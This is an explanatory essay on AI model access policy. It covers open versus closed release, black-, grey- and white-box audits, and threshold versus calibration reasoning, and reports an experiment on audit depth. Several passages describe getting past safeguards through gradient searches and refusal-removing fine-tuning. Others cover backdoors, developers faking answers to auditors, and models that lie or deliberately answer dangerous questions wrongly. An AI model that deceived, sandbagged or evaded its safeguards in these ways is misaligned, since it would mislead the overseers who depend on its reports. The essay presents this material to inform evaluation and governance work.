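# How much access to grant to an advanced AI model: fixed thresholds and continuing adjustment

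## What does granting access to a model involve?

An advanced AI model is a program that a developer has trained on enormous quantities of text and other data to write, reason, produce code and carry out tasks on a computer. Access to a model means what a person or organisation is able and permitted to do with it. Most users type into a chat window. Businesses build models into their products, government institutes test them for dangerous abilities, academic researchers study how they work, and the developer's own staff can usually inspect and change their internals. In most cases, the company that trained the model still decides who may do what, and when.

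Wider access lets more people benefit from a model and lets outsiders check the developer's claims about it. It also gives more people the means to misuse the model, and it can expose trade secrets. The balance between these benefits and risks depends a good deal on what the developer hands over.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. It can adapt a model to legal drafting, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a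 model on the developer's servers and receive the answers. Unlike a chat window, it allows thousands of automated requests.

Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the word "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these values, and a user who can see them learns how likely the model was to write something else. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output, so they vary with the input while the weights stay the same. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's score on a chosen objective.

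Safeguards are measures developers take against misuse and malfunction, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious users. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers combine safeguards in layers because any single layer can fail; in tests, sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. Many of these layers are separate from the model's weights, so a person who downloads only the weights gets the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. For this reason, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system (the model plus its interface, filters and logs).

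### Which part, in which style, for whom

Asking whether a model is "open" combines several questions. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, split an access decision into three parts. The first is the aspect of the model being shared, which may be its weights, code, training data or outputs. The second is the access style, meaning what the recipient may do with that aspect, such as sampling outputs, inspecting internals, fine-tuning or modifying. The third is the access group, meaning the people who receive the same permission, such as the developer's staff, a government institute, outside auditors, vetted customers or the public.

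A company that lets vetted customers fine-tune a model through an API, while keeping the weights on its own servers, has chosen which aspect of the model to give access to, in what style, and to which group. It could also let the public sample from the same model and let an auditor read its activations. An access tier is a bundle of access styles and safeguards that a developer offers to one group.

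Kembery and colleagues think developers can be too careless or too cautious in granting access. Careless access may spread unsecured models around the world, while too much caution may hold back useful applications, concentrate decisions in few hands and delay safety research that is easiest to do while models are still fairly harmless. They also admit that there was little data on which access style leads to which benefit or harm. This is a serious gap in a scheme meant to guide decisions, though the scheme does at least make clear what researchers would have to measure.

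### How far inside

Researchers describe the depth of access with terms from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, an auditor might put five hundred chemistry questions to a model and mark the answers. Grey-box access opens some of the internals. If the auditor can also see log-probabilities, she can estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, without asking the same question hundreds of times and counting. White-box access opens everything, including weights, activations and gradients. She could then use the gradients to search systematically for an input that gets past the model's refusals.

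Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also writes the training objective. Readers therefore learn little from being told that an auditor had "grey-box access" unless they are also told what the auditor could do.

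Casper and colleagues describe two further categories of access. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any procedure on a model remotely but not copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's internal tests, none of which comes with the weights.

### Degrees between closed and open

Debate about releasing AI research used to centre on which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this was the wrong central question because a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can copy and inspect, but a developer can also let people use it without giving away its design. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access and defines it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user".

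Granting access to a model involves two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or it could turn away customers who intend to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Without them, use controls do little, since someone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

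Shevlane's example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full chatbot. Shevlane thinks no intermediate amount of such information would let a recipient do only good things with it.

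*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the options for releasing a model into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
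| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Automated requests, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BigScience's BLOOM |

Towards the open end of the gradient, outside audits and community research become easier, but misuse becomes harder to control. Staged release, in which access widens step by step, is more a way of moving along the gradient than a position on it. Gating, or choosing who gets access, is a separate decision that a developer can make at several levels. For example, a hosted model may be open to everybody, while a downloadable one may be open only to approved researchers.

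### What a developer can take back

A list of six evenly spaced levels tends to hide the break between the API level and the downloadable level. When a model runs on the developer's servers, every request passes through them, so the developer can cancel a customer's account, add a filter, switch off a feature that has turned out to be dangerous, or shut the model down. These changes apply from the next request, and the user has no copy to fall back on.

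When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download a complete copy to a machine the developer does not control, and pass it on. Deleting the original file does not affect existing copies. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model or for what, so openness can leave decision-makers knowing less about the risks, as Kembery and colleagues point out. Restricting downloads to a chosen group helps only as long as every member keeps the file private. Stability AI planned a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first through a hosted service and publishing the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

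Withdrawing API access cannot undo what users did while they had it, and a determined user may be able to infer some details of a model's design from its log-probabilities. The developer's power to change or retire a model also inconveniences honest users. Researchers need the same version to repeat an experiment later, so Bucknall and Trager ask developers to keep old versions available. Still, a developer who grants too much access through an API can restrict it from then on, which is not possible once the weights have been published.

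Deep access to a model need not be permanent. Under de facto white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's internals as thoroughly as someone who has downloaded it, but the developer can still end that access at any time.

### Available is not the same as usable

Permission to download a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people can use it in practice. It divides accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and tools) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language).

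Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, show how large the gap can be. At the model's original precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and cost roughly $25,000 when they wrote, so the model needs 11 of them. Processing the longest inputs the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens, takes another 123 gigabytes and a twelfth chip, for a total of about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes, or 41 chips by the same arithmetic. Someone using another party's copy through an API could instead pay $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens.

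These costs offer only limited protection. They would stop a hobbyist and many university groups from buying the machines, but would hardly stop a criminal organisation with a company's budget, and anyone can rent chips by the hour. Cheaper methods of fine-tuning also exist, and developers distil large models into small ones that run on a personal computer. A closed model can even be more accessible than an open one, because some people, including malicious ones, can use a well-designed chat window but would have no idea what to do with a file of weights.

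### Why there is no single ladder

People can have different kinds of access to a model, so it is hard to say in general who has "more." Suppose an auditor may read a model's activations but has only one week, while a customer may send requests through the API all year but sees only the answers. The auditor might find a hidden flaw that the customer would never notice, and the customer might come across a failure that appears once in ten million requests.

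Charnock and colleagues divide outside evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. The three vary separately. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week, whereas the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers who sign it, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. More of one kind of access makes up only slightly for less of another. Log-probabilities can save an evaluator some time by reducing the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate. But extensive documentation is of little use to a team with five days, and no amount of it makes a deliberately hidden behaviour easy to detect from outputs alone.

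Developers can also give different people different kinds of access to the same model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that researchers could have special logins with deeper access than paying customers get. How much access researchers need depends on their work. Bucknall and Trager, who looked for the least access that would suffice for different kinds of safety research, found that sampling was enough for many current tests of what models can do, while research into how models produce their answers often requires inspecting and altering the internals. Kembery and colleagues therefore warn against describing access as a single "spectrum", which suggests that usefulness rises in a straight line with openness, whatever the component or purpose.

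There are two broad views on how much access to grant. The threshold view is that more access adds nothing beyond a fixed level, so the task is to find that level and stop there. The calibration view is that whoever controls a model must keep adjusting the level as models, safeguards, users and rival systems change.

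## What would it mean for the right level of access to be a threshold?

People who call the right level of access a threshold may mean that more access stops bringing benefits at some point (a saturation point), that the risks become unacceptable at some point (a risk limit), or that a task is impossible with less than a certain amount of access (a required minimum). These claims are easy to confuse. Evidence for a saturation point is not evidence for a risk limit, and either can exist without a required minimum.

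### Saturation points

A saturation point is the level of access beyond which more access brings no benefit for a given purpose. Suppose a museum trains a small model to identify butterflies, and visitors want to know which species they have photographed. Once they can upload a picture and read the answer, they would learn nothing more about the butterfly from the model's activations and weights. This case has no risk limit, because nobody could do serious harm even with a full copy of the model. It has no required minimum either, because a visitor who is allowed to upload only one picture a day still gets some benefit.

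The saturation point depends on the purpose. A researcher studying how the museum's model recognises wings would want the activations that the visitors have no use for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that the gains from deeper access shrank at different depths for different auditing tasks, and that deeper access sometimes made the results worse.

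### Risk limits

A risk limit is the level of access beyond which the expected harm is unacceptable. Take a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. People who defend computer systems might benefit from every increase in access, up to and including downloading the weights, because many of them cannot send confidential code to another company's servers. Their benefit has no saturation point, and there is no required minimum either, since even a chat window would help them find some flaws. But attackers would benefit too, and a government might judge the expected harm from publishing the weights unacceptable.

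Other industries express such limits in numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A plant whose risk falls between those figures gets neither label, so a numerical limit need not be a single figure.

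These thresholds are limits on risk, so the amount of access they allow can vary. The same threshold permits wider access if a developer's safeguards improve, and less if its models gain dangerous abilities. In 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under that condition, two companies could release equally capable models and only the one with weaker safeguards would cross the threshold.

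### Required minimums

A required minimum is the least access someone needs to do a given task adequately. Suppose a teacher gives students a tiny, harmless language model and asks which of its internal units respond to the word "river". Without the activations they cannot do the exercise, so there is a required minimum. If they also get the gradients and then the training data, they can keep learning about why those units respond, so they have not reached a saturation point. There is no risk limit, because the model is harmless.

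*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. Developers can produce very different models from the same training data, training procedure or "skeleton" (the architecture without the learned weights), so an auditor who sees only these cannot tell how the finished model will behave. Black-box access is not always enough, since a model's outputs do not show what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need the entire training pipeline. The more an auditor receives, the closer she comes to being able to rebuild the system, and the more harm a leak could do.

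Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more than black-box access the auditor needs. The auditor might presume that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, choose an acceptable error rate, and work out what evidence would overturn the presumption at that rate. The minimum access she needs therefore depends on how sure she has to be, and also on what other evidence exists. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. If the employer has enough records of past decisions, the auditor can use them to calculate how often the tool selected people in each group. Otherwise, the city's rules let her use invented applications, and then she needs to query the tool.

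A required minimum can also exceed the risk limit. For example, an audit might require a copy of the weights while the developer judges the risk of theft from the auditor's computers unacceptable. No amount of access then satisfies both conditions. The developer has to give up the audit or reduce the risk in some other way, perhaps by having the auditor work at the developer's offices.

### Finding the best level

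None of these thresholds is necessarily the best level of access. Let *a* be the level of access, B(*a*) the total benefit at that level and R(*a*) the total expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The best level is the one with the highest net benefit, B(*a*) − R(*a*).

If access could vary smoothly, and each increase brought less benefit and more harm than the last, the best level would be where a little more access adds as much harm as benefit, or B′(*a*) = R′(*a*). Real access usually comes in steps, so the developer should keep increasing access as long as the next step adds more benefit than harm.

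The best level is therefore normally below the saturation point, where more access stops adding benefit. If access still adds harm at that point, the developer has already gone too far. If access increases in separate steps, however, the last step that adds benefit may be worth its harm, and the best level is then the saturation point itself. The best level is never beyond the saturation point if every step adds harm.

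The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer is deciding how much access to give a group of outside testers, and can express benefits and harms in the same units, say millions of dollars. The last increase in access, giving the testers a copy of the weights, adds no benefit because they can already run every procedure they need remotely.

| Step | Added benefit | Added harm | Net benefit so far | Net benefit if harms double | Net benefit if harms fall to a tenth |
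|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sampling through an API | 40 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 39.8 |
| 2. Log-probabilities | 25 | 5 | 58 | **51** | 64.3 |
| 3. Fine-tuning | 12 | 10 | **60** | 43 | 75.3 |
| 4. Remote access to all internals | 3 | 20 | 43 | 6 | **76.3** |
| 5. A copy of the weights | 0 | 40 | 3 | −74 | 72.3 |

The right level of access is initially three steps. The third step, fine-tuning, adds 12 in benefit and 10 in harm, while the fourth, remote access to the internals, adds only 3 in benefit and 20 in harm. A developer who continued to the saturation point, which comes after the fourth step, would reduce the net benefit from 60 to 43. If all the harms double, fine-tuning adds 20 in harm, more than its benefit, so the right level is two steps. If the harms instead fall to a tenth of their original values, remote access to the internals adds only 2 in harm, so the right level is four steps.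 The saturation point stays at four steps because the benefits have not changed.

Stopping before the first step that does more harm than good works here because each step adds less benefit and more harm than the one before. It can go wrong when a step has little value on its own but makes a later one valuable. Suppose three steps add benefits of 10, 2 and 30 and harms of 3, 5 and 6. A developer who follows this rule takes only the first step, for a net benefit of 7, but all three steps together would give 28. Kembery and colleagues warn that benefits may not rise in a straight line with access. When the pattern is irregular, the developer has to compare total benefit and harm at every level.

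### The costs of too much and too little access

Kembery and colleagues call access "miscalibrated" when it is either too generous or too restrictive. Besides spreading unsecured models, overly generous access may make it easier for people to get around a model's safeguards or extend its abilities, for instance by studying its internal reasoning. Attackers might also use an unsecured older model to break the safeguards of a newer one, and work their way up to the most capable models.

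Overly restrictive access holds back useful applications and safety research, and it harms some people more than others. For example, a model may work badly in languages with little text online, and if its developer does not allow fine-tuning, speakers of those languages cannot improve it themselves.

Access to one model can also affect the safety of later ones. Wide access today may let researchers find ways to make a later model safer, but it may also give attackers a tool for breaking that model's safeguards. A developer who draws the benefit and harm curves for one model at one moment leaves out both effects, and there is too little data on the size of either to assume that they cancel out.

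### The argument for calibration

The general argument for continuing to adjust access has two premises:

Premise 1: The best level of access depends on the model's capabilities, its safeguards, its users and the alternatives available to them.

Premise 2: These change over time.

Conclusion: The best level of access changes over time.

Premise 1 follows from the marginal analysis because each of the four factors can shift a curve. A more capable model usually offers more benefit and more potential for harm. A better filter lowers the harm from access through an API. Careful users do less damage than careless ones with the same permissions. A dangerous model adds less harm if attackers can already get something similar elsewhere.

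A formal model supports the premise too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for an AI model that people could use for attack or defence. The developer can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it to everyone, publish the weights at once with default safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed at which attackers find a substitute and the amount of casual misuse. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The share in which controlled access was best rose from 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

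These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The exercise shows that plausible changes in circumstances can reverse the ranking, but not how often they will.

Commey also works out when there is a point at which the developer should switch from controlled access to wide release. The faster sophisticated attackers can obtain a comparable model elsewhere, the less a developer achieves by withholding its own. In a simplified version of Commey's model, there is exactly one speed at which the two options are equally good, provided that control is better when these attackers have no substitutes and release is better when they find them almost at once. There may be no such point if misuse by less skilled attackers is severe enough to make control better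 at every speed, or if the benefits are large enough to make release always better.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and it holds even for a model whose weights never change. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, point out that users get better at writing prompts and that people share software online that extends what a model can do. A level of access that was safe last year may therefore enable more harm this year. Kembery and Reed want developers to commit to reviewing their access decisions as uses and technologies change.

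However, the conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because the best level can depend on something without changing every time that thing changes. In the five-step example, taking three steps remains right as long as the harms stay between 15% and 120% of the original figures. Changes can also offset each other, for instance if a new model is twice as dangerous but its safeguards prevent half the harm. At most, it follows that the best level changes when circumstances change enough to make another step worth taking, or an earlier one no longer worth keeping. To recommend frequent revision, a defender of calibration also needs to show that the benefits of revising the level outweigh the drawbacks.

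### When a fixed level works better

A fixed level works well where harm jumps sharply at one step. If the benefits in the five-step example stayed the same, but the first three steps added a harm of only 1 each and the fourth added 300, three steps would be right even if the actual harms were anywhere from twelve times smaller to eleven times larger. A developer could set its policy at three steps and leave it unchanged for years. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model may be such a jump, since the developer loses most of its control at once.

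Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone, so access can be adjusted only before that step. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution about irreversible kinds of access. The chance of learning more is another reason to wait. But the level of access at which harm jumps depends on the model. Publishing the weights of the museum's butterfly model causes no jump in harm, so a rule against ever publishing weights would give up the benefits in that case without preventing one.

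Access also needs little adjustment when the facts behind the decision barely change. For example, a developer may be supplying an old model to the same few hospitals, for the same task, while much better models are freely available. If several reviews in a row lead to the same decision, the developer can reasonably review access less often.

Sometimes the best level changes and the developer should still leave access alone, because revision has drawbacks, including the need for new evaluations and the disruption to users. If the harms in the five-step example double and the developer stays at three steps, the net benefit is 43 instead of 51, a loss of 8. If the harms fall to a tenth, staying at three steps loses only 1. If revising access itself reduces the net benefit by 5, it is worth doing when the harms have doubled but not when they have fallen to a tenth. A company that has built a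 product on a fine-tuning service may have to rebuild it when the developer withdraws the service, and Kembery and Reed accept that withdrawals can do real harm if the developer handles them carelessly.

Frequent revision also makes it easier for a developer to justify the decision that suits it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. They admit that such a limit also gives companies a reason to produce a low estimate. This is a good argument for fixing the acceptable risk in advance, but a weaker one for fixing the level of access, which can vary while the limit on risk stays the same. Kembery and Reed's proposal partly combines fixed thresholds with continuing adjustment. Developers would state in advance the conditions under which they would widen or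 withdraw access, and would review those conditions from time to time.

### What the curves leave out

The analysis so far has treated access as a single quantity. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) similarly places openness on a scale from 0 to 1, which it describes as a modelling abstraction. In practice, the value of deeper access often depends on how much information and time come with it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access, so a step that looks worthless in a one-week evaluation may be valuable in a two-month one. The steps may therefore have no single order, and a developer who tests each change separately can miss a worthwhile combination.

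The curves also combine benefits and harms that fall on different people. Suppose the developer in the five-step example receives all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. It would choose four steps, because remote access to the internals gives it a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2. With everyone's harm included, that choice reduces the net benefit from 60 to 43. Recalculating more often would not correct this, because the developer's calculation leaves out the harm to other people.

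Even a total that includes everyone's harm may not settle what is fair. A large gain for a model's customers can outweigh a serious injury to a few people who never used it. Koessler and colleagues observe that choosing a test for acceptable risk reflects an ethical view, which people rarely state. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Such a rule protects particular people even where the total benefit would be higher without it.

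Finally, nobody can yet draw either curve with much confidence. There have been few serious incidents from which to estimate risk, and the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious groups, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies also measure added risk against different baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises the focus on catastrophic misuse for leaving out slower damage, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms.

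How much these errors matter depends on their size. If the true harms in the five-step example are 25% higher than the developer thinks, taking three steps instead of two lowers the net benefit by only 0.5. If the true harms are ten times higher, one step would have given a net benefit of 20, but three steps give −93.

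## Does deeper access keep improving outside evaluations?

If outside evaluation has a saturation point, an evaluator's results should stop improving at some depth of access. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by increasing an auditor's access one step at a time and measuring the quality of the audit at each step. They studied three auditing tasks and also varied the auditor's data and computing power. Deeper access barely improved estimates of a model's fairness, but auditors needed it to catch a developer who tampered with the model's answers. For detecting lies, one increase in access improved results greatly, and further increases helped very little.

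### How the experiment worked

The auditor in each task was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained. A probe receives information about the model under audit and estimates, for example, how likely an answer is to be a lie.

Each level of access gave the probe more to read and included everything from the levels below. At the lowest level, the probe received only the question and the model's output. The next level added the numbers behind the output, which for a language model are log-probabilities. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, this number is the logit, a raw score that the model converts into a yes or no. Further levels added activations from the neural network's hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output. The probe first received activations from the hidden layer nearest the output, then from layers further back.

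Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of access, data (the number of queries the auditor could make) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe). They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and tested the probes on cases that were not in the training data.

The results can be drawn as level curves, which join combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If a curve connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, deeper access does not improve the audit. In a negotiation, an auditor who is refused a model's activations can use the curves to see whether more queries would make up for them.

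### Fairness depends mostly on the number of queries

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a hiring model, it could be the difference between the share of men and the share of women the model recommends. If *f* is the model's prediction and *A* marks the group, the gap is |E(*f* given *A* = 1) − E(*f* given *A* = 0)|, where E is the average.

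Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the gap in treatment varied widely. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses. They measured the probe's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

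Deeper access lowered the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no predictions were enough for an accurate estimate.

The fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outputs alone if she sees enough of them. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for half of each group, and the auditor estimates the gap by comparing the shares she observes. With two queries per group, the standard error of her estimate is 0.5, which makes it nearly worthless. With 50 per group, it is 0.1. She may learn more about each decision from activations, but they don't increase the number of decisions she sees. An auditor checking a hiring tool for this kind of bias should therefore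 probably ask for more queries before she asks for access to the model's internals.

### Catching a dishonest developer

An auditor who sees only outputs has to trust the developer to report them truthfully. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats a particular applicant. If the model would reject him, the developer could send back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept.

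The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and made the substitution hard to spot. The model gave the substitute input the opposite answer, but the input resembled the original and the model was about equally confident in both answers.

They measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms if manipulation is rare.

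With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the logit then added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, but the one nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That average includes probes trained with a single query per model, which did little better than chance, so an auditor with more data would do better.

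Access matters here because a "yes" looks the same for every applicant. The layer nearest the input probably keeps some information about the applicant that later layers have lost, so an auditor who can see that layer can check whether the answer fits the question. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only once the probe had something to compare.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how well the developer cheats. In another version of the experiment, the researchers substituted the most similar input with the opposite answer, regardless of the model's confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with logits close to zero, and a probe that could read the logit caught nearly all of them. A required minimum based on such clumsy cheating would be too low for a developer who cheats carefully. Even the harder version of the experiment assumes that the developer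 hands over real activations, but from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues note that detecting invented activations would take a more sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency.

### Lies in large language models

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether simple statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

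The following AUROC figures are averages over the four models for the largest probe. A transcript is one question with its reply.

| What the auditor can read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Also a summary of the log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also five further hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

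Access to one hidden layer provided nearly all of the benefit of seeing inside the model. This is the study's clearest evidence for a saturation point, though the task exaggerates the effect. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe that has reached 0.981 has little room to improve with more access. Deeper layers might have helped more on a harder task.

More data partly made up for missing access. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.904) were still slightly worse than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.924). The result varied widely between models. The larger set without hidden layers did much worse for Qwen (0.884 against 0.983) but better for Mistral (0.883 against 0.849). An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

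Mistral also seemed to gain more from deeper layers than the other models did, probably because those layers restored information that compression had removed. The researchers had compressed each layer's 5,120 activations into 256 numbers so that small probes could read them. With 3,000 transcripts, the largest probe reached 0.961 with one hidden layer and 0.989 with all six. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 0.994 with one layer and 0.997 with six when it was given the uncompressed activations.

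### When more access made the audit worse

A real auditor will not know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so Goyal and colleagues tested the probes they had trained on instructed lies on other kinds of lies, without retraining. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

Access still helped with some unfamiliar lies. In one test, a model that usually described itself as, say, supportive would claim to be selfish. Full access raised the AUROC on these lies from 0.725 to 0.806 for Llama and from 0.654 to 0.793 for Gemma. In another test, a user announced a harmful plan and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denied knowing it. Full access raised Qwen's AUROC on these lies from 0.628 to 0.870. However, most of the honest replies admitted knowledge while the lies denied it, so the probe could have scored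 well by telling "yes" from "no". When the researchers kept only the denials, the AUROC with full access was 0.624.

The result was different when a model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.411 with the reply alone, rose to 0.570 with log-probabilities, and fell to 0.492 with all the hidden layers. Mistral followed the same pattern, ending at 0.471. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so an auditor with full access to either model would have done about as well by guessing at random.

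Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe overfit, meaning it learned details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Every lie it trained on came from a model that had been told to lie, so the activations may have reflected the instruction as well as the lying. A model that lies without being told to would not show signs of that instruction. Hidden layers contain many such details, while the log-probability summary has only eight numbers. Consistent with overfitting, going from 100 to 3,000 training transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 when the probe could read hidden layers, but raised the score when it could not.

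Deeper access cannot make the best possible audit worse, because an auditor can always ignore extra information, but it can make a particular method worse without the auditor noticing. For example, a lie detector that uses the model's hidden layers may do worse on a new kind of lie than one that ignores them. The auditor would need examples of the new lies to discover this, and if she had them, she could train the detector on them.

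### How far the results reach

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark in which the models mostly lied on request. The researchers also knew every correct answer, so they could train and grade the probes. An auditor of a new model does not have thousands of its replies already labelled as lies or truths.

The scores come from the probe designs that the researchers tried, so they are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. Where a curve flattens, these probes stopped improving with more access, but a better method might still extract useful information from the deeper layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that access helps than that it has stopped helping.

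The access levels also end at activations. Nobody in the experiment received gradients, fine-tuned a model or read its training data, and the study did not measure the value of documentation or a longer audit. Even if the benefit of reading activations levels off, other kinds of access or more time could still improve an evaluation.

### What an evaluator can miss from outside

Casper and colleagues base their case against relying on black-box access largely on these other techniques. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who finds no dangerous behaviour may have asked the wrong questions. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor by chance, but may be able to find it by examining the model's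 internals. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box results depend on the evaluator's skill at drawing out a model's abilities, so a poor score may reflect weak testing.

This is compatible with Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is a minimum, since a minimum need not be enough for every audit. Black-box access was nearly enough in the fairness experiment but useless in the manipulation experiment.

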